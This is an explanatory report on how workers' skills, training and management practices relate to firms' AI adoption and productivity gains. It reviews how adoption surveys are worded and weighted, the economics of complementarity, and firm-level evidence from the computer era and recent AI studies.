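# Skills, training and management as conditions for firms to gain from AI

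## What do skills, training, management and AI adoption mean, and how are they measured?

Workers' skills and the quality of management are two common explanations for why some firms adopt artificial intelligence (AI) earlier than others and get more out of it. Firms can buy much the same AI tools at much the same price, but they use them unevenly. In June 2026, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), 58% of information and communication businesses used AI, against 13% of construction businesses. Some of that gap reflects the work itself, since bricklayers, for example, have little need to generate text. The gap between large and small firms is harder to explain this way. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, note that large UK firms are 10 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than smaller ones, and that the difference has persisted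 as language models have become cheaper and easier to use. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that smaller firms were behind in every European country in the study.

The claim that skills and management explain such gaps can mean three things. It may mean that firms with skilled staff and good management adopt AI earlier, or that they gain more than other firms that use AI. It may also mean that skills and management cause the difference, so that a firm that trained its staff or improved its routines would do better with AI than it otherwise would have. A well-run firm might buy every new technology early without gaining more from AI than other firms do, so evidence of early adoption doesn't show larger gains. Well-run firms also tend to have more cash and better data, so larger gains don't show that skills or management caused them. Firms that chose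 AI already differed from those that did not, and comparing the two groups mixes AI's effect with those earlier differences, a problem economists call selection.

Researchers usually measure the gain from AI as labour productivity, which is output, value added or sales per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity is a stricter measure of output that accounts for the labour, capital and materials used.

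### Skills, training and organisation

Human capital is what a firm's workers and managers know and can do, whether they learned it at school, in training or on the job. General education is the easiest part to measure, for example by the share of staff with degrees. AI expertise is specialist skill in building, choosing or running AI systems. Knowledge of the business is what an experienced claims handler or site manager has, and firms cannot buy it from a vendor.

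*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes a case that depended mostly on employees' knowledge of their own work. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, and applied it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. KPMG did not train a model, but its staff had to know migrations well enough to judge which of three million documents to give the assistant. Castellacci expects that firms finding new uses for bought AI will need this sort of knowledge and the organisation to apply it, while firms building their own systems will need specialists and computing infrastructure.

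Training adds to human capital, but it is a poor measure of how much a firm has, because firms often train when they are short of skills. The ONS found that around 62% of UK businesses that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier were training or retraining existing staff, and that these businesses were more likely than others to invest in their workforce. A firm that does a lot of AI training may therefore be ahead of other firms or trying to catch up with them.

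Structured management practices are observable routines for monitoring performance, setting targets, solving problems, and promoting and rewarding staff. Organisational capital is a broader term for the lasting value of a firm's routines, structure and ways of working, including much that a checklist could not record. Coyle and colleagues measure the routines. They acknowledge the distinction but use the two terms interchangeably, as is common in this literature.

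Two further terms, complement and precondition, describe how such inputs relate to AI. G(low) is the productivity gain that AI brings to a firm with weak skills, and G(high) is the gain at an otherwise identical firm with strong skills. Skills and AI are complements if G(high) is larger than G(low), and the interaction effect is the difference between the two. Skills are a precondition only if G(low) is zero. If AI raises output per worker by 2% at the weakly skilled firm and by 6% at the strongly skilled one, the interaction effect is four percentage points, but the weakly skilled firm still has a reason to buy AI. In the foreword to Colajanni's study, Vladimír Dlouhý, president of the business association Eurochambres, writes that skills and organisational change are "essential" to turn adoption into measurable gains. This is a claim that they are preconditions, and a positive interaction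 effect would not be enough to support it.

### How a few answers become a management score

The World Management Survey measures management practices through telephone interviews. Trained interviewers ask managers open questions, such as how the firm tracks output or deals with poor performers, and grade each answer from 1 to 5 against written descriptions of weak and strong practice. The firm's score is the average of these grades. Interviewers can press for examples, which makes it harder for managers to bluff, but each firm's score requires an interview.

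The US Census Bureau's Management and Organizational Practices Survey and the ONS's Management and Expectations Survey use multiple-choice questionnaires instead, which allows much larger samples. For the 2023 UK survey the ONS approached more than 53,000 businesses with at least ten employees, and 27% responded.

Each answer on the form has a value from 0, for the least structured option, to 1, for the most structured. Coyle and colleagues average the values for 16 questions in four areas: continuous improvement, key performance indicators, targets and employment practices. A simplified example with an invented firm uses one question from each area and four evenly spaced options per question. The firm fixes problems and acts to prevent a repeat, but has no routine for anticipating them (0.67). It tracks only one or two performance indicators (0.33), sets no targets (0) and promotes people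 purely on performance (1). Its score is the average, 0.5.

Among the 1,292 British firms in the main analysis by Coyle and colleagues, the average management score was 0.594, with a standard deviation of 0.163. Moving from the worst to the best answer on a single question adds roughly 0.05 or 0.06, about a third of a standard deviation, so a few answers can separate a firm that looks well managed from an average one. A high score means only that the person who filled in the form reported that the firm has certain routines. Those routines may be bad, or staff may ignore good ones.

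The management score's questions on employment practices cover training, so a study that compares the effects of management and training is partly comparing the score with one of its own components. To measure management as workers see it, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, adapted the personnel questions of the World Management Survey and put them to workers.

### Why adoption rates disagree

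AI adoption means a firm's or worker's reported use of AI at work. Recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI in Census Bureau data, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in another survey, and the figure was 78% in a survey of senior executives.

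Question wording explains much of the variation in measured AI adoption. From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase reflected the new wording rather than a sudden rise in AI adoption.

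Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight specific AI technologies for any business purpose. In 2025 only 4% of EU firms used AI in production, but Bick and colleagues found that about 20% on average used it for at least one purpose, most commonly marketing and sales. This broad definition of use is why firm surveys seemed for a while to put Europe ahead of the United States, while worker surveys put it behind.

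Wording does not explain the whole gap, though. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European ratio to the US production figure for early 2025 and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, twice what the broader Census question later gave. The same ratio would imply 45% for October 2025. The economists suspect that one general question misses uses that a list of named technologies would catch, and two special Census supplements with fuller questions did produce higher rates. The European ratio may also not hold in the United States.

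The highest adoption figures come from executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them, mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers, and found that 69% of firms across four countries were using AI: 78% in the United States, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Respondents chose from a list of uses that included text generation (41% of firms), robotics (9%) and autonomous vehicles (3%), and a firm counted as a user if they selected at least one. The median firm had about 250 employees, and Yotzov and colleagues weighted the answers by employment everywhere except Australia.

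Weighting by employment means counting each firm in proportion to its workforce. If nine firms have ten workers each, a tenth has 910, and only the big one uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but the employment-weighted rate is 91%. The difference is smaller in the official US data, where Bonney and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the executives' higher rate to weighting, but on these numbers it explains 14 points of a 60-point gap.

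British data make the rest of the gap harder to explain. The ONS uses nearly the same list of technologies as the executive survey, so wording cannot explain much, yet in June 2026, half a year after the executives answered, it found that only 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI. The gap was wider in early 2025. Technopolis Group, working for the UK government, found 16% of businesses using AI between February and May, while Yotzov and colleagues found 61% between February and April. Who answers, and which firms agree to join a central bank's panel, probably matter a good deal. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are the best informed about their own firms, and their panels do track national output and employment closely. This supports the panels' data on sales and jobs, but it does not show whether a finance chief and an office manager mean the same thing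 by "using AI".

Leaving out some firms can change an adoption rate just as much. In the matched UK panel that Coyle and colleagues built from the 2020 and 2023 surveys, 8.6% of firms used AI in 2023, 18.5% said it was applicable but had neither tested nor used it, and half said it did not apply to their business. The main analysis keeps only the first two groups, which raises the adoption rate to about 32%. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 41%, but only among businesses that handle digitised data. In the United States, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure is based on payments data from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are not a random sample of American firms.

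All of these rates count any use of AI, and most use is light. In June 2026, only 10% of UK businesses using AI described their use as extensive, and they used 1.6 AI technologies on average across all businesses with AI, up from 1.4 in late 2023. The executives in the four-country survey spent 1.5 hours a week using AI themselves, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity so far. Large UK businesses are more likely to use AI than the smallest ones, but among businesses that use it, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees called their use extensive, against 9% of those with 250 or more. Large firms were also much more often unsure. Studies of adoption may therefore identify different firms as leaders than studies of heavy use.

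In ONS data, 55% of employed and self-employed people reported using AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. Some of those people use AI to study outside work, and others use tools at work that their employer didn't buy and may not know about.

### The newest official figures

Adoption has risen so fast in 2026 that year-old rates are badly out of date. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a rise of 11 percentage points in Germany in one year, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points in Finland. For the United States, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the Census Bureau's fortnightly results, which rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later.

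| Place | Period | Firms covered | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Employers of all sizes | 24.6% | Kent Applied, from Census data |
| United Kingdom | June 2026 | 10 or more employees | about 35% | ONS |
| Germany | 2026 | 10 or more employees | 37% | Destatis |
| Finland | Spring 2026 | 10 or more employees | 55% | Statistics Finland |
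| European Union | 2025 | 10 or more employees | about 20% | Bick and colleagues |

The American figure is the lowest of the 2026 rates, partly because the survey asks a general question and covers a two-week window. The American rate also varies with firm size, but does not rise steadily with it. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for those with one to four. The series broke again on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term was formerly AI.

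### Which AI the studies observe

"AI" may also mean different technologies in different studies. Coyle and colleagues point out that several leading firm-level studies use data from before 2022, and so from before ChatGPT. In the 2019 US data, only about 3% of firms used AI. Coyle and colleagues' own UK data, from 2023, cover the first year of chatbots but predate the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

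Some of the older research also infers adoption indirectly, from patents or the make-up of a firm's workforce. If a researcher counts a firm as an AI adopter because it employs people with AI skills, the finding that adopters have more AI expertise follows from the definition. Even where the measure is sound, a firm that gives its staff chatbot subscriptions in 2026 faces a different problem from one that needed data scientists to build a forecasting model in 2018, and may need different skills.

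## Why might AI pay off only with skilled workers and good management?

The case for expecting AI to pay off mainly in capable firms comes from the economics of complements. Let f(AI, management) stand for a firm's output, with each input set to 1 if the firm has it and 0 if it doesn't. A badly managed firm with AI then produces f(1,0), and a well-managed firm without AI produces f(0,1). AI and management are complements if

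f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) > 0.

The left-hand side is AI's gain at a well-managed firm, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus its gain at a badly managed one, f(1,0) − f(0,0). With invented numbers:

| | Output without AI | Output with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak management | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| Good management | 105 | 112 | 7 |

AI adds 7 to a well-managed firm and 1 to a badly managed one, so the complementarity is 7 − 1 = 6. Reading down the columns gives the same answer, since good management adds 5 to a firm without AI and 11 to a firm with it. The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so a badly managed firm that has bought AI has more reason than before to improve its routines.

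In this example, AI adds 1 to output even without good management, so good management is not a precondition for AI to raise output. But if AI costs 3, the weakly managed firm loses 2 by buying it, while the well-managed firm gains 4. A manager who concludes that AI is "useless without good management" may therefore be right about profit but wrong about output. The same algebra applies if we replace management with skills.

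How strongly AI complements skills and management depends on whether gains are measured in units of output or in percentages. If AI raised output by exactly 5% at every firm, it would add 5 units at the weak firm and 5.25 at the strong one, so AI would complement skills and management in units but not in percentages. Most studies use percentages, and in the table those gains are 1% at the weak firm and about 6.7% at the strong one.

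### Two tests, and how they go wrong

If AI and good management are complements, firms should tend to have both or neither. Suppose AI brings a gain of 1 to a weakly managed firm and 7 to a well-managed one, and each firm buys it when the gain exceeds the cost. The cost varies between firms, perhaps because some have tidier data. Firms whose cost lies between 1 and 7 will buy AI only if they are well managed, so a survey will find more AI among well-managed firms.

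A survey could find the same pattern even if AI and good management were not complementary. Suppose a firm's output is 100 with neither, 101 with AI alone, 105 with good management alone and 106 with both, so that AI adds 1 either way. If firms with rich parent companies pay for both AI and management consultants, and other firms can afford neither, AI and good management will be perfectly correlated in the survey.

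The other test compares the output of firms with neither input, one of them, or both, usually in a regression that includes AI, management and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product is the interaction effect. A shared cause can mislead here too. In the earlier example, the outputs were 100, 101, 105 and 106. If the firms with both inputs also had an exceptional chief executive who added 6 by other means, the researcher would observe 112 instead of 106 and calculate a complementarity of 6 when the true value is zero. If every AI user had such a chief executive, well managed or not, the extra output would cancel out of the formula. The bias arises when the advantage is concentrated in firms with both inputs, where one would expect to find a good chief executive.

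Selection can also hide real complementarity. A badly managed firm that buys AI probably has a special reason to, such as an unusually repetitive workload. If such buyers gain 4 where a typical weak firm would gain 1, the researcher observes 104 instead of 101, and the estimate falls from 6 to 3. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, showed that the direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns to each are correlated. They also showed that several procedures can be biased in the same direction, so a study that passes both tests may not have ruled out a shared cause.

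Their remedy is to find something that affects whether firms adopt one practice but is unrelated to the hidden returns. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, used differences in how steeply Canadian regions tax higher incomes. Steep taxes make bonuses less attractive but have no obvious direct effect on who makes decisions inside a firm. If firms that offer fewer bonuses for tax reasons also delegate less, the link between bonuses and delegation is more likely to be real. No comparable regional policy changes how well firms are managed, which is one reason why evidence on management and technology is mostly weaker.

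### How skills and management could raise AI's return

A hypothetical insurance office shows where the extra gain might come from. Each claim takes a handler two hours, including half an hour to write the decision letter. An AI assistant now drafts the letter and the handler checks it in ten minutes, which saves 20 minutes per claim and lets the handler process up to 20% more claims. But a supervisor whose day is already full must approve every claim, so the office settles no more claims than before.

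The office first had to find a use that suited the tool. Drafting letters is a good choice if the AI does it reliably, but deciding fraud cases may be a bad one. Telling the difference takes people who know the work, and they often have the least time to experiment. Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, describes such a case in IESE Insight's *How to put AI to work in your organization* (2026). A multinational gave an AI sales assistant to its entire sales function. Over 20% used it at first, but within weeks usage fell to around 5%. The sales engineers had quotas to meet, and the tool did not yet work well enough to justify the time they spent on it. Technical experts tended to lose interest fastest, and Sadun suspects that they gained less from the tool and felt more threatened by it.

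Checking the output depends more on skill than on management. An experienced handler may notice within ten minutes that a draft cites the wrong clause. A new recruit who has to look up each clause might take half an hour, so the AI saves no time, or might miss the mistake and send the letter. Measurement matters because handlers can feel they are working faster even when the office as a whole is not. A firm that already tracks settlement times and complaints would find the queue at the supervisor's desk. Without those figures, it might conclude that the software was a success, or cancel it for the wrong reason.

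Once the office has found the queue, it has to change the work. It could let handlers approve small claims themselves and have the supervisor inspect a sample. Managers would have to make that decision about authority even if the office bought a better AI model. If the number of claims is fixed, the office must also move handlers to other work, or the time saved will not raise output. Sadun followed a large bank that automated routine tasks in its branches, promised not to lay anyone off, and asked staff to spend the freed time on harder work such as loans. The automation raised productivity even though staff kept doing the easy tasks, but the bank had hoped for a larger gain. Sadun argues that staff did not switch because long-serving employees in particular had built up skills in the old tasks and were not prepared for the new ones.

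Good practice then has to spread beyond the team that found it. The multinational with the sales assistant started again with a small group of "champions" who tested the tool, then brought in well-connected colleagues to vouch for it. It returned to the whole sales force only after settling on the most promising uses, and it also began to measure whether people used the assistant. Sadun considers middle managers the key to this because they know what holds individual workers back and can give them time or redesign their jobs. The evidence from IESE Insight comes from a few companies that gave a researcher access, so it can illustrate these mechanisms but not show how often they decide the outcome.

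The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish between AI as a "point solution", which improves only one task, and a "system-wide" change, in which the firm also reorganises the tasks around it. Using AI to draft letters is a point solution, while changing who handles claims, who approves them and what the office measures is a system-wide change. The distinction also affects how widely the evidence on AI applies. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that most demonstrated productivity gains come from fairly self-contained work with plenty of data, such as software development and customer support. They expect less of this to carry over to factories, where changing one process affects machines, material flows and staff elsewhere.

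When a task is self-contained, a skilled worker may be enough for AI to pay off. For example, a freelance translator who receives a text and sends it back can gain from AI without a manager. Management becomes more important the more a task is tied to other people's work.

### What happened with computers

Much of the theory predates AI. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalised it in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), where they argued that a new technology may improve efficiency only if a firm changes many practices together. The table gives an example. Suppose AI costs 3 and better management costs 6. A firm that starts with neither loses 2 if it adds only AI, and loses 1 if it adds only better management. If it adds both, it gains 12 at a cost of 9, for a net gain of 3. Such a firm could try each change separately, reject both on good evidence, and never learn that making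 both changes would be profitable.

Their argument was a mathematical model, and evidence from firms' use of computers came later. In *Beyond Computation*, a review of firm-level research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) concluded that much of the value of information technology (IT) came from the changes in processes and working practices it made possible. They also noted that many of the benefits appeared as better quality, convenience or variety, which output statistics may miss.

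Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, applied both tests to American firms. They asked about teamwork, employees' control over the pace and methods of their work, and employee involvement. IT, reorganised workplaces and new products tended to occur together and were more productive in combination, and firms that adopted them also used more skilled labour. However, the study tracked IT over time but measured how each firm organised its work only once. It therefore could not observe firms reorganising, and a shared cause could well explain the results.

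#### American owners in Europe

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) better separates the effect of management from that of a firm's surroundings. Productivity growth accelerated in the United States after 1995 but not in Europe, although computers cost much the same in both. American firms might have benefited from America's large market and many graduates, or from how they were run. To distinguish the two, the study compared workplaces in Europe owned by American firms with those owned by other multinationals or by domestic firms.

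The British part of the study covered more than 11,000 workplaces outside finance from 1995 to 2003. In industries that use IT heavily, such as retail and wholesale, 10% more IT capital per worker was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker at American-owned sites and about 0.1% more at other sites. These estimates compare each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between sites cannot explain them. The American advantage did not appear in other industries, and when Bloom and colleagues pooled all industries using the same comparison, it was too small to distinguish from zero. American-owned sites also adopted more IT, with about 10% more IT capital per worker than sites owned by other multinationals, after allowing for industry and size.

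Bloom and colleagues used takeovers in the IT-heavy industries to test whether American firms had simply bought British workplaces that already used computers well. Before a takeover, the sites that American firms later bought got no more out of their IT than the others, and the estimate for them was slightly lower. After the takeover they got more, but only in the second and third years, which would fit an owner that needs time to reorganise.

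The takeover result is the closest this literature comes to observing a change in management, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The study had only 261 observations from before takeovers, too few to rule out that the American buyers chose better firms. The difference between the periods before and after was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large almost one time in ten. An American owner may also bring new products, suppliers and software as well as new management. The advantage remained when the study accounted for several such differences, including software and the worldwide size of the parent company.

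To measure management directly, the researchers interviewed managers and matched their answers to accounts and data on computers for 720 firms in seven European countries. They focused on people management, meaning how firms hire, promote and reward staff and deal with poor performers. American-owned firms again got more out of computers. When the analysis allowed the return to computers to vary with people management, this advantage fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

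At a firm with average people management, 10% more computers per worker was associated with about 1.4% higher sales per worker. The figure was about 2.8% at a firm one standard deviation above average and close to zero at a firm one standard deviation below. If taken literally, these estimates make decent people management nearly a precondition for gaining from computers, but the analysis assumes that the return rises in a straight line with the management score, and the near-zero figure partly reflects that assumption. The British data suggest that good management is not a precondition, since sites that were not American-owned still gained from IT, though less than American-owned ones.

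The same firms passed the adoption test, since a score one standard deviation higher went with around 13% more computers per worker. Two other results give less support to a general claim about skills and management. Target-setting, monitoring and shop-floor operations showed no significant interaction with computers, though all the estimates were positive. The share of employees with degrees showed no significant interaction either, although British data that used wages as a stand-in for skills gave weak support. The researchers measured management only once, in 2006, so the European data cannot show what happened when a firm improved its management.

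#### Computers in police departments

Garicano and Heaton (2010), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied US police departments from 1987 to 2003, when most computerised. Economists can measure police output by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Departments that used more IT trained their officers more and were more likely to require a college education, but they did not solve more crimes or have less crime.

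Part of this was a measurement problem. According to Garicano and Heaton's 2007 working paper, recorded offences rose by about 10% when departments began keeping records on computers. The increase came from crimes such as larceny, which victims and officers often leave unrecorded, not from homicide. Better records therefore made computerised departments look worse. Correcting for this brought the estimated effect of IT on crime close to zero, but did not show a benefit.

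Clearance rates were higher, however, in departments that used computers as part of Compstat, a system that the New York Police Department introduced in 1994. Under Compstat, departments map crimes as they happen and hold local commanders to account for them in regular meetings. The survey had no question about Compstat, so Garicano and Heaton identified it by five elements: computerised crime analysis, a set method for solving problems, the use of results to set priorities and evaluate officers, deployment by area, and better-educated officers. Departments with all five had clearance rates about 2.2 percentage points higher, or roughly a tenth of the 22% average. In Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* (2026), Garicano puts the gain at 3.2 points. None of the five elements had much effect by itself.

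IT alone brought no measurable gain, so this looks like a precondition. But the Compstat result comes from comparing different departments, because the survey asked about these practices only from 1997 and the answers were inconsistent from year to year. Departments that put all five elements in place may just be better departments. Garicano and Heaton acknowledge that this would inflate their estimate, and call the evidence "only suggestive". The comparison also shows only that the full package went with better results, not that computers were an essential part of it. Jack Maple, the transit lieutenant whose ideas led to Compstat, had started with crayons and 55 feet of wall, and four of the five elements could have achieved the same results with paper maps.

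Evidence from this period on complementarity is mixed. Dostie and Jayaraman (2008), in *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity*, found large returns to using computers, but also that computers and reorganisation could be either complements or substitutes, and that the gains from reorganising depended on the industry. A later study of police technology, funded by the National Institute of Justice, concluded that the technology's effects depend partly on how well it fits what officers do, since responding to incidents requires different information from preventing them.

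The computer-era research makes a good case that some firms gained more from IT because of how they managed people. It provides much weaker evidence that other firms gained nothing, and little evidence that every kind of good management helps with every kind of technology.

### Is AI like the computers of the 1990s?

Sadun and Garicano both expect the pattern seen with IT to repeat with AI. Sadun argues in IESE Insight that management may matter even more for AI than it did for IT, because AI has a wider range of uses. A general tool leaves more for the firm to work out. Someone has to decide what a chatbot is for, whereas payroll software already has a set purpose.

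However, AI may need fewer complements than older business software, which often required staff to learn its menus and codes and firms to hire specialists to adapt it. Current AI takes instructions in plain language, can write any code a firm needs, and can supply expertise the firm lacks. In the table, this would raise the output of the weakly managed firm with AI. If that output were 106 instead of 101, the complementarity would fall from 6 to 1. At 108 it would be −1, so AI and management would be substitutes and the weakly managed firm would gain more from AI than the well-managed one.

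Some experiments fit this idea for workers' skills, including one in a call centre where the least experienced staff gained most. AI may also replace a little management. Sadun took part in an experiment at a consumer goods company in which individual specialists in research or marketing, each working with an AI assistant, came up with ideas as good as those from human teams of experts. Managers bring the right people together, and the specialists with AI needed less of that.

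AI that carries out long tasks alone could make skills and management either less or more important. It needs less day-to-day supervision, and a firm that is bad at coordinating its staff may benefit from having less to coordinate. But a mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it, and someone who hasn't followed the work will find it harder to spot. A firm can test conventional software once and then mostly trust it, because it usually fails in the same way each time, but AI output varies and can be fluent and wrong, so the firm has to keep checking it. If unchecked errors brought the weakly managed firm's output down to 98, the complementarity would rise to 9, and that firm would be better off without AI. The payments company Klarna, another of Sadun's examples, replaced 700 customer service jobs with AI agents and later hired some people back.

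Whether good management helps also depends on the type of AI. McElheran and colleagues describe two ways of running a factory. In the first, the factory makes goods to order, keeps little stock and relies on workers to deal with problems as they arise. In the second, it makes goods for stock and depends on forecasts. Many structured management practices come from the make-to-order approach, which puts responding quickly ahead of prediction. Earlier forecasting software helped mainly high-volume plants with few products. A factory could therefore have a high management score and still be poorly suited to AI that forecasts demand, though the same management practices might help it use a chatbot.

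New firms further complicate the comparison because they can arrange their work around AI from the start. An established firm has to undo its existing arrangements first, which may lower its productivity for a while. A start-up with few formal routines would score badly on a management survey, but it would not have to remove delays caused by work waiting for a supervisor.

The value of workers' skills and the value of good management may therefore diverge more with AI than they did with computers. In the insurance office, a better AI assistant would help the new recruit write a letter as good as an experienced colleague's, so experience would become less valuable for that task. More letters would also reach a supervisor who was already the bottleneck, so changing the approval rules would become more valuable.

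## Do firms with more skilled workers adopt AI earlier?

In most firm-level studies, companies with more educated or more technical staff were more likely to use AI. The evidence is strongest for IT engineers and workers with postgraduate degrees, and weakest for the education of managers and founders. Most studies record whether a firm used AI in a given year, not when it started. Few firms used AI in those years, so the users were early adopters by today's standards. However, they mostly adopted predictive software, such as tools that forecast sales or recognise images, rather than chatbots.

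### General education

*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 15 OECD countries between 2017 and 2023. Researchers with access to each country's survey data ran the same statistical code, so differences in method explain less of the variation between countries than usual. In Denmark, the Netherlands and Portugal, they could also match the surveys with records of each firm's employees, including their education.

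Among firms of similar size and age in the same industry, those where the share of workers with tertiary education was 10 percentage points higher were more likely to use AI, by 5.3 percentage points in Denmark, 2.4 in the Netherlands and 1.5 in Portugal. These differences are large, given that Calvino and colleagues put recent AI adoption at 10% of firms or less. Part of the variation between the three countries may reflect how many firms use AI in each, because no characteristic can raise the probability by much where hardly any firms do.

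A firm's share of graduates may reflect the kind of work it does as well as its workers' skills. A manufacturer with a design department and a large head office employs more graduates than one with only a shop floor, and has more documents, forecasts and customer data that it could use AI for. Both firms are in the same industry in the statistics, so controlling for industry doesn't remove this difference.

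Experience is also human capital, and some evidence links it to AI adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, followed 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was higher where more of the workforce was aged 25 to 49, and lower where more was under 25 or over 50. The researchers suggest that workers in the middle group have more experience on the job than the young and less fear that AI will automate their tasks. The pattern was weaker in the industries most exposed to AI. Because the study compares industries, the pattern may not hold between firms within an industry.

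### Did the educated workers come first?

Firms might adopt AI because they already have educated staff, but they might also hire such staff as a result of adopting it. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) looked for both effects in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. They used online CVs to reconstruct the workforces of about 1,200 listed American companies outside the technology sector, and measured each company's AI investment as the growth in its share of AI-skilled employees between 2010 and 2018.

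The middle column of the table compares companies whose share of staff with a given qualification differed by 10 percentage points in 2010. It gives the difference in their later AI investment, in standard deviations. The right-hand column gives the change in the workforce at companies that invested one standard deviation more in AI.

| Highest qualification | AI investment, 2010–2018, if the 2010 share was 10 points higher | Change in share of workforce, 2010–2018, with more AI investment |
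|---|---|---|
| College degree | −0.05 | +3.7 points |
| Master's degree | +0.09 | +2.9 points |
| Doctorate, including law degrees | +0.18 | +0.6 points |

Companies that invested in AI therefore tended to have more educated workers beforehand, and their workforces became more educated afterwards, but the qualifications differed. Companies with many holders of doctorates and master's degrees in 2010 later invested more in AI, as did those with many science and engineering graduates. Companies where a college degree was the most common qualification invested slightly less. Yet workers with college degrees were the group that grew most at companies investing in AI, while the share of staff without a degree fell by 7.2 points. Saying that more educated firms adopt AI would be too broad, because both a bank full of business graduates and a drug company full of chemists would count as educated.

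Babina and colleagues measure AI investment by the hiring of AI specialists, which weakens their results for 2010. Companies that can recruit these specialists easily will appear to invest more. Companies with many scientists probably find recruiting them easier, and the researchers offer this as one explanation for the results. The measure also misses companies that bought AI from a vendor without hiring specialists, although the researchers report that companies tended to buy AI software and hire AI staff together. Education and industry together accounted for only about 13% of the differences in AI investment between companies.

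The later changes are harder to date, because the study measures AI investment and the change in the workforce over the same eight years. The new AI specialists do not explain the rise in education, since the results were similar when the researchers left them out. The results were also similar when they used an instrumental variable based on the supply of AI-skilled labour, which supports the view that AI investment led companies to hire more graduates. But companies with good access to AI graduates may also have good access to other graduates, which could explain some of the extra hiring.

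### AI expertise

Few surveys record how many AI specialists a firm has, so most researchers use IT staff as a stand-in. In the OECD study, firms that employed IT specialists were more likely to use AI in five of the six countries with data. Firms that already used many other digital technologies were more likely to use AI in all nine countries where the researchers could check. Much of the apparent effect of specialists may therefore come from the systems their firms already have. But controlling for those systems can hide part of the specialists' contribution, because specialists may have set up the databases that AI now uses.

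The most detailed study, *Human after all* (Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues, 2025), matched a survey of about 9,000 French firms with employment records and found that 11% of firms used AI in 2018. It sorted skilled staff into six groups, by seniority and by whether their work was in IT, in another technical field or non-technical. After allowing for a firm's sales, age, capital, industry, region, broadband and business software, the share of IT engineers in its workforce clearly predicted AI use, but the shares of the other groups, which included other engineers, IT technicians and executives, did not.

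Firms may have hired engineers because of AI, so Fontanelli and colleagues used each firm's staffing in 2011, when hardly any French firm can have been using AI, to predict its staffing in 2018. They estimate that a 10-percentage-point higher share of IT engineers raised the probability of using AI by 1.5 points, close to the 1.7 points from a simple comparison. Firms that used AI in 2018 already had a share of IT engineers about 3 points higher than other firms in 2010, and the gap did not widen noticeably before 2018, so they do not seem to have been recruiting in preparation for AI.

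A firm that employed many programmers in 2011 probably also had managers who liked new technology, and it may have had the same managers in 2018. Staffing in 2011 would then predict AI use even if the programmers contributed nothing. The result held when the researchers dropped the most productive tenth of firms, the largest tenth, and the tenth with the most IT engineers, so a few technology leaders do not explain it. But some managers at the remaining firms also like new technology, and the data include no measure of this.

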